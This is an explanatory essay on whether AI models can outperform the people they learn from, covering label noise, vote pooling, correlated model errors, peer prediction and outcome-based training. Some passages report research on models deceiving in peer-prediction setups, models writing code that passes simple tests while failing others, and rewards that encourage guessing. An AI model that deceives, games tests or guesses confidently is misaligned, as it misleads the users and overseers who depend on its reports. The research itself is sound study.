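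*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) went much further, adding 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11 in every 101 were correct, compared with 10 if all had been random. The network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. In the paper's account, wrong labels push the network's weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the pushes from the small surplus of correct labels add up.

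They then made the errors less random by concentrating more of them on a single wrong category. Accuracy barely changed until that category became about as common as the correct one, and then it dropped. So a teacher that is wrong most of the time is less of an obstacle than it sounds, as long as the correct label is still the most common one for that kind of image, which is the same condition as in a vote.

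### Choosing the right expert

The results so far assume that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about cryptography. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. It can remove independent errors (denoising), favor people who know the subject (selection), or combine facts from different people (generalization).

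To study them, the researchers built an artificial world from a network of real facts in Wikidata, a public database. They replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts, each with some correct beliefs and some false ones, wrote paragraphs of simple sentences of the form "The [relation] of [one thing] is [another]". The researchers trained a language model, GPT-2 in the first two experiments, on these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete such sentences correctly.

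In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had an independently chosen false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth and the other 80 held different false beliefs.

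For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, but was more accurate in some areas than others. The experiment varied how far experts kept to what they knew. With a setting called α, an expert whose accuracy in an area is s writes down any given fact in that area with probability:

p = α × s + (1 − α)

At α = 1, an expert who is 90% accurate in one area and 5% accurate in another writes down 90% of the facts in the first and 5% in the second. At α = 0.8, the figures are 92% and 24%, so a much larger share of what the expert writes is uninformed. The model's accuracy rose steadily with α. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert was ignorant of at least nine tenths of the world.

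Selection can work without a vote when experts write more about what they know. Suppose that a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and a test covers the two fields equally. Each scores 60%. If both write equally often about everything, a model that samples at temperature 1 also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law, and the doctor 80% of the text on medicine, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The proof that sampling can't beat the best contributor doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally to every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, sampling can beat both only if the better-informed one tends to supply more of the text.

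A model can answer correctly where most people are wrong if the minority who know better write much more about the subject. Suppose 90 people in 100 believe a myth and the other ten are specialists who know better. If everyone writes equally often, only 10% of the statements are correct, and lowering the temperature makes the model even less likely to give the correct answer. If each specialist writes 20 times as much on the subject as each non-specialist, 200 of every 290 statements are correct, or 69%, and a low-temperature model gives the correct answer every time.

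But people with misconceptions often do write about them, as the superstitions and urban myths in TruthfulQA show. And when specialists are wrong, a model that favors them will repeat their mistake.

Where the data records who gave each answer, developers don't have to rely on the experts' writing more. Guan and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina, which eye doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors in their data agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time. Three networks differed in how they used the doctors' grades:

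- A network trained on the doctors' average opinion made errors on 23.83% of the test images.
- A network that predicted each doctor's opinion separately, and then averaged the predictions, made errors on 21.86%.
- A network that also learned how much weight to give each predicted doctor made errors on 20.58%.

The correct grades came from three retina specialists, who discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The study compares networks with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them beat the best doctor. Its training method is a bigger limitation for shared errors. The network learned how much weight to give each doctor by trying to match the opinions of other doctors who had graded the same image, so it would have given less weight to a doctor who noticed something that everyone else missed.

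*REALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, estimating each annotator's reliability using only the answers and who gave them. It treats each answer as a mixture of the correct one and a random guess, weighted by the annotator's expertise. This is a reasonable way to model annotators who don't know the answer, but it doesn't account for misconceptions. If most annotators make the same mistake, the method will treat their agreement as a sign of expertise.

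### Combining facts that no single person held

Suppose one person knows that Mara works for Velt Mills, and another, who has never heard of Mara, knows that Odo Karsk founded Velt Mills. Neither can say who founded Mara's employer, but a model that has learned from both might. This is generalization, the item on Abreu and colleagues' list of three that comes closest to producing new knowledge.

In their experiment, each expert knew a single area and wrote only true statements. To show the model what a two-step question looks like, the researchers added up to 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same area. They then asked questions that combined facts from different areas, which no expert could have answered. They used a model with one billion parameters because the task was harder.

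The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as always naming the most common founder, would have scored about 20%. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from combining them. Adding more two-step examples to the training data steadily raised its accuracy. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference.

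Accuracy improved much more, to above 60%, when the model wrote out the intermediate step, the name of Mara's employer, before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since the model only has to recall one known fact and then another. Current systems routinely reason in writing before they answer, so the 34% figure probably understates what they can do with facts scattered across their training text.

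### Can any of this correct a shared error?

Denoising can clear the lowest two bars, and by a wide margin when people's mistakes are independent. It can't clear the third, because when the most common answer is wrong, a low temperature makes the model more likely to give it. Selection can clear all three bars when the comparison is with the general public, if better-informed people supply more of the text or the training method gives them more weight. It doesn't help against a consensus of the specialists themselves, because there is no better-informed group to select.

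In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, the model used combination to beat every expert on the two-step questions, since none of the experts could answer any of them. But nobody held a wrong answer to those questions either, so there was no consensus to correct. The researchers had also removed all false statements from that part of the experiment for simplicity, so it didn't test whether combination can correct a shared error.

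In principle it can. For example, every guidebook might credit a bridge to a famous engineer, while a town archive says the bridge was completed in 1820 and a biography says the engineer was born in 1815. Together, the two dates show that the guidebooks are wrong. Even if nobody has read both the archive and the biography, a model trained on all of these texts has the information needed to discover the error.

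The model may not notice the conflict. If somebody asks who built the bridge, it can answer from memory without comparing the dates, and in the experiment direct recall was far more reliable than combining facts. Even if the model notices the conflict, it has to decide which statement to reject. The engineer's name appears in hundreds of guidebooks and each date in a single source, so a model that goes by popularity will conclude that one of the dates is a misprint. To reject the guidebooks' claim instead, it would need some reason to trust a town's records over guidebooks whose writers may have copied each other.

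Abreu and colleagues' artificial world would be a good place to test this. Researchers could have every expert assert the same falsehood, give different experts true facts that together rule it out, and see which answer the model gives with and without written reasoning. The paper also leaves out what it calls skill discovery. If the archive had burned down, no combination of the remaining texts would reveal the mistake, and someone would have to examine the bridge.

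## Can pooling answers reach the truth when most of them are wrong?

A model that learns from many people pools their opinions during training. Developers can also pool answers afterwards, by asking many people or models the same question and combining their answers. A plain vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Some other ways of combining answers can, but only if something besides the number of votes distinguishes the voters who are right.

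### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Suppose n people estimate a series of quantities. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance v, which is their average squared size. If the errors are independent, the variance of the group's average is v/n. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, it is larger:

variance of the average = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

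A group of m independent people would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 opinions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten such opinions count as 2.7, and a million count as only 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

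The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes. In the invented crowd of 101, where 5% of the questions fooled everyone, the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.16, and the formula gives the crowd an effective size of six independent people. But it would take about nine independent people of the same ability to match the majority's score of 95%. By either count, most of the 101 people add almost nothing to the crowd's accuracy.

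### How far models' mistakes overlap

Models trained separately by different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

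Random choice is a low standard, because test writers include wrong options meant to be tempting. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the overlap among accurate models. If the key is wrong and the best models all give the true answer, they appear to share a mistake.

Shared knowledge doesn't explain all of the overlap, however. Models also seem to share habits in how they choose answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The characters gave no reason to prefer any option, but some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

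Because of these overlaps, a group of models provides much less information than the same number of independent models would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models scored 0.843, while the best model scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 0.75, so it cleared the lowest of the three bars but not the second.

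Manrique and colleagues blame the shortfall on shared misconceptions. Those probably explain part of it, but an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote stronger ones, and a few of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models hadn't been given. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but can't recover it. This overstates what the group knows, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

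Voting can help a little even when models make some of the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models that read the same news sources and decided how 1,189 real events had turned out. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point more than the best model. The models were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions, and were right on 97.9% of those, so agreement is useful evidence on a typical question. But all three models were wrong on the other 2.1%, and nothing in their votes distinguished these errors from the correct answers.

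### Asking one model many times

A common technique called self-consistency pools answers from a single model. The developer has the model work through a problem several times, with some randomness, and takes the most frequent final answer. This often helps in mathematics, because faulty lines of reasoning tend to produce different answers while sound ones produce the same answer.

When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, voting over more attempts makes the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over several hundred attempts will almost always pick the 40% answer, so it will be right far less often than a single attempt.

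Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how often the most frequent answer is wrong by drawing 200 answers to each of 128 problems from two sets of competition mathematics. On MATH, it was wrong for 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. On the AIME, a harder contest, the range was 4% to 76%. On separate sets of yes-or-no questions, making the answers more random by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases.

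No way of combining answers consistently beat a single answer on those yes-or-no questions, which covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because an automatic checker can filter out wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since self-consistency works without a checker. The number of possible wrong answers probably matters too. Wrong answers to a mathematical problem can differ from one another, but all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

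Averaging a model's repeated answers can add little when its errors don't scatter around the truth. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, hundreds of times each. Each model's answers to a question varied independently around its own wrong estimate rather than the correct value. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were worth only as much as 1.1 answers with uncorrelated errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%.

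Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with asking each of them repeatedly, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also argues that polling different models is better than resampling one because their errors overlap less.

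Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model by treating its most frequent answer as the correct label. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and each attempt that matches the most frequent answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is therefore the probability of that answer, and training pushes that probability towards 100%. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, it becomes more reliable without any human labels.

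In the example with 30% right answers and 40% identical wrong ones, the same training rewards the wrong answer and gradually eliminates the right one. Someone who could check answers could have found the right one within a few attempts before training, but afterwards the model might no longer produce it. A model can still improve overall if its most common answer is right on most questions.

### Giving some voters more weight

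If some voters are known to be more reliable than others, a weighted vote can overrule the majority. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that, when errors are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p on two-option questions is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one person of the first kind outvotes seven of the second. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

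Negative weights were useful in a study of forecasting. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market, a site where people bet on outcomes. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 (lower is better). A weighted combination, with weights learned from 160 older questions, scored 0.241, better than any single model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. The size of a model's weight depended more on how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than on its accuracy.

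Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the learned weights only took the forecasts from worse than an uninformed guess to slightly better. On a set of 208 mostly older questions, the human market's closing prices scored 0.098, while the models' average scored 0.266. Traders could follow the news until the market closed, but even the market's prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored only about half as high as the models.

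Douven had settled questions to learn from. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates reliability without any known answers, for cases such as several doctors classifying the same patients. In a simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Give every question a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate how reliable each person is by comparing their answers with the provisional ones. (The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, such as calling a sick patient healthy.)
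3. Use these estimates as weights to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose two experts are each right 95% of the time and three other people are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote among the five is right 91% of the time. Judged against the majority's answers, the experts appear to be right 89% of the time and the others 67%. These estimates are rough, but weighting votes by them already gives the two experts more combined weight than the other three. With enough questions, re-estimating everyone's accuracy against the weighted vote, round after round, brings the estimates close to the true figures, and the weighted vote is then right 96% of the time. It correctly overrules the majority on about 6% of the questions, where both experts are right and the other three are wrong.

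Suppose that the three weaker voters learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time. They are always the majority, so step 2 rates them as perfect. It rates each expert as right only 59% of the time, because that is how often an expert agrees with the textbook. Further rounds don't change these ratings, and the method ends up 60% accurate, far worse than either expert. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's model to answers from several language models, which could realistically share errors because their training data overlaps. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, and even a few questions with known answers would show that the three weaker voters are often wrong.

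### The surprisingly popular answer

Reliability weighting requires the same people to answer many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that needs only one question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

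Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with these invented numbers:

| What people believe | Share of the crowd | Vote | Predicted share of "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 80% | Yes | 95% |
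| Harrisburg is the capital | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% "yes" votes. The actual share is 80%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule selects it even though four people in five disagree. The rule works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get the question wrong, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree with them.

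The rule therefore depends on some people knowing the truth and on the crowd as a whole underestimating how many do. Prelec and colleagues guarantee this in their proof by assuming that everyone starts from the same background beliefs, updates them correctly on private information and reports honestly. Real misconceptions can violate these assumptions. If the people who thought Philadelphia was the capital had known that their view was disputed and predicted only 70% "yes" votes, the average prediction would have been 72%. Since 80% actually voted "yes", that answer would have been surprisingly popular, and the rule would have selected it. The rule can also promote a fringe belief. If 2% of people think that the Earth is flat and the crowd predicts 1%, the rule selects their answer.

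So far the rule has not worked well with language models. Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested it and several related rules on 871 code reviews judged by four models. All the rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, although their confidence was better calibrated. Ai and colleagues argue that the rule exploits a bias in human crowds that is much weaker among models. The rule also depends on a minority that has learned something the others haven't, and a group of models trained on much the same text may not include one.

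Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were better at predicting each other's answers than at judging what was true. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. They take this as a sign that the rule tends to pick the wrong answer on some subjects. But the exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A plain vote by any of the five models was right on just 9% to 29% of the 35 questions, so reversing that vote would have worked about as well as reversing the rule.

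### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction also uses predictions about other people's answers, but to reward good answers instead of choosing among them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, called the expert although it can be very weak, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is:

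score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source scores 0.92. If it misleads the expert into lowering the estimate to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The idea is that participants who understand a problem can help predict both the right answer and the mistakes others will make, while those who don't can't help predict a better-informed answer.

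Qiu and colleagues damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and had a 135-million-parameter model, acting as the expert, score them. They then trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. It recovered most of its lost accuracy without any correct labels. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly gave worse results.

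This is a striking result for such a weak supervisor, but it restored ability the model had before it was damaged. The same training had little effect on undamaged models. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were also honest, so truthful answers were in the majority from the start.

In other tests by Qiu and colleagues, the scores exposed deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where popular misconceptions are probably more common.

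The paper also proves that each participant's best strategy is to report their "personal answer" if everyone else does the same and all participants and experts share the same background assumptions. This proof concerns honesty rather than truth, since a personal answer can be false. If all the participants consistently said "yes" when they meant "no", and the expert knew it, their answers would predict each other just as well and earn the same scores.

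When most participants share an error, a correct answer can score lower than the wrong one. Suppose 90% of participants believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The expert starts at 50% for either answer and, after seeing one participant's answer, expects an 80% chance that the next will agree. Repeating the myth then scores 0.33 on average, compared with −0.78 for the correct answer. Someone who knew how common the myth was would score better by repeating it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that participants know nothing about each other's answers beyond what their own answer implies.

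Longer answers might reduce the problem. A participant could write that knuckle-cracking is harmless but that many people think it causes arthritis, which would help the expert predict the popular answer. The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words, long enough to include this. But then a participant could earn much of the reward by describing what others believe, without being right about arthritis.

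The guarantee also covers only a participant who deceives alone. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert. When two or three participants deceived, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants. With a much weaker expert, honest participants still scored higher when two deceived, but the results were mixed when three did. Models that learned the same misconception from their training text can give the same false answer without coordinating, and each would be honestly reporting its own answer.

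## What changes when answers can be checked against the world?

Methods that pool or predict opinions tend to reward a misconception when most participants share it. Checking answers against something other than opinion removes that reward. When a model is trained on outcomes, it attempts a problem many times, and the developer scores each attempt using evidence such as a proof checker's verdict, the result of a game, a biopsy or the outcome of an event. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

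Take knuckle-cracking again, and suppose that a medical trial has settled the question. If the model repeats the myth with probability p, and earns 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the myth, its average reward is:

reward = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

The reward is highest at p = 0. The share of people who believe the myth decided the result in both pretraining and training on ratings, but it doesn't appear in this formula.

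Popular belief still matters indirectly, because pretraining determines which answers the model tries, and training has nothing to reinforce if none of them is correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one correct answer. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance falls to 6%.

Researchers at Anthropic met a related problem when they used Claude to look for flaws in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. In prompts that Willison quotes in a 2026 post on the work, the researchers complained that models tended to assume the problem was impossible and not try. The models may have learned this assumption from human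 writing, though the prompts alone can't establish that.

A check also covers only what it tests. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that passed two simple tests and failed many others. If a developer rewards only the final answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses earns the full reward half the time.

### Winning instead of imitating

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was an early demonstration. It first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, much as a language model learns from text. It then played against versions of itself and learned from the results. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that the network trained on results won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate.

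In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared a network trained on human moves with one trained only through self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting experts' moves but better at winning. A later program, AlphaZero, used the same method in chess and beat Stockfish, which Zhang and colleagues had to weaken before their imitation-trained models could compete with it.

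### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct as firmly as the rules of a game settle who won. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

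The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version.

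People can trust the result without reading millions of lines, as long as they confirm that the short formal statement at the top means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If every number theorist shared a mistaken belief about some intermediate step, a proof that relied on it would fail the formal check.

The proof went far beyond what any person had managed, but it didn't contradict the majority, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true. It still bears on the third bar, because Lean would equally have certified a disproof. Here Lean checked a finished result, but developers also use automatic checks as training rewards in mathematics. Those rewards probably contributed to Claude's ability, though we can't tell from the proof how much.

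### The elliptic-curve seeds

A smaller discovery did contradict what people in the field had been told. Many websites and devices prove their identity with ECDSA, a digital signature standard that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. It uses mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Each of NIST's standard curves has a coefficient derived from a 160-bit string called a "seed". The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had picked them to create a hidden weakness.

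According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made the seeds from a humorous phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas would have put the phrase through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse. Anyone who guessed the phrase could confirm it at once, but guessing was the only way to find it. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize for the answer and described the search as a password-cracking challenge.

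There was no phrase. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026). Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains the method that had actually produced the seeds:

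1. Start a standard random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock.
2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time, and try each block as a seed.
3. Reject any seed that doesn't give a valid curve.

The 1,842nd block starting from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. Valsorda wrote a separate program to confirm the results. The match can't be a coincidence, because two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even 8,000 blocks for each second would give only about 5 × 10¹¹ candidates, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

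The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and neither Valsorda nor anyone else has found out why some were dropped. But the clock would have left the NSA with about 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, even on generous assumptions, and the best-known scheme for planting a weakness needed 70.

Claude's answer was checked against the published seeds, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had trained it on this problem. The employee's decision to leave out the popular theory may have helped, since Yao and colleagues found that claims included in a question influence models' answers. Running the same model with the theory included would test that. This consensus was fairly easy to overturn, because the mistaken story relied on fallible memories and most cryptographers had been right about the more important question of whether the curves were safe.

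### Diagnosis and screening

A medical diagnosis is harder to check than a proof. Microsoft tested its system, MAI-DxO, on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), an "orchestrator" coordinates a simulated panel of experts. It first selects questions about the patient's history, then tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Earlier comparisons of AI with doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions, on which AI systems now often score 100%.

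EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without | 47% |

The study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send such complex cases to specialists or a team, and the study included neither, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The margin over generalists is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how the system would do against the doctors who usually handle these patients.

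Each answer counted as right if it matched the expected diagnosis. In the journal's complex cases, that diagnosis often rests on a tissue sample or a laboratory result, which can prove doctors wrong even when they all agree. But someone still had to think of ordering the test and interpret it correctly, so the expected diagnosis could contain a misunderstanding that doctors everywhere share.

MAI-DxO was only measured against these diagnoses. It coordinates existing models, and IT之家 reports that improvements in those models account for much of its accuracy, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. Some of their skill may come from outcome-based training in other subjects, but they were also trained on a great deal of medical text, and the study can't separate the two effects.

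Several doctors object to the conclusions people draw from such studies. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, wrote with colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that AI alone was likely to outperform doctors, with or without AI, at the cognitive parts of medicine. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming Doctors* (Landymore, 2026) reports the reply of John Whyte, who heads the association. He argued that some of the studies the article relied on were simulations instead of blinded experiments, and that another had found that most patients struggled to get useful expertise out of a chatbot.

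The second objection is more damaging for MAI-DxO, because its simulated patients answer whatever it asks, while real patients forget, misunderstand and leave things out. An earlier study partly answers the first objection. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that in this study OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, but it recommends treating such models as aids until hospitals have tested them prospectively. Microsoft plans a prospective study in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

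Other objections have little to do with accuracy. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on a framework in which the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but argues that Emanuel and colleagues neglect what doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment. Both positions could be reasonable even if a system were right more often than doctors.

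Breast cancer screening has produced better evidence than simulated cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Such software generally learns from past mammograms labelled with biopsy or later follow-up results, so patient outcomes informed both the AI's training and the trial's measure of accuracy.

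The trial could also count some errors that every reader had made. A cancer that everyone misses on the image may be diagnosed before the next screening, and is then called an interval cancer. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rise in detection is therefore more certain than the benefit to patients, especially since some of the extra cancers found may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. Radiologists made the final decisions, so the trial compares radiologists using AI with radiologists who didn't have it.

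### Forecasts and market prices

A forecasting question has no answer key when the model answers it, so the model can't be graded against a human misconception. But the outcome is a noisy check. Suppose an event with a 30% chance happens. A forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, and one who wrongly said 60% gets a better score of 0.16. The first forecaster will score better over many questions, but a single result can't distinguish a shared misjudgement from bad luck.

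The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) compared leading models with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. After an adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The models were not trained specifically to forecast from outcomes, but they already forecast better than the general public. A straight-line projection had them matching the superforecasters around the end of 2026. The models in Douven's study, by contrast, were much less accurate than a prediction market's prices.

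In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on real outcomes. They gave it prediction-market questions with relevant news headlines and rewarded it according to what had happened. The model matched or beat o1, a leading model of the time, in accuracy and was much better calibrated. In a trading simulation, its bets returned more than 10%.

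A market price is a pooled opinion, weighted by how much people will stake on it. To profit from it, a model has to disagree with the crowd and be right often enough to cover its losses, so this result comes closer to the third bar than the other forecasting results do. The bets were simulated, though, so they didn't move prices, and a real trader might not have found anyone to take the other side.

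### When guessing pays

Training on outcomes can make a model both more accurate and less reliable. A reward of one point for a correct answer with no penalty for a wrong one encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while not answering earns zero.

OpenAI illustrated the effect when it announced Kalai and colleagues' paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy alone, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

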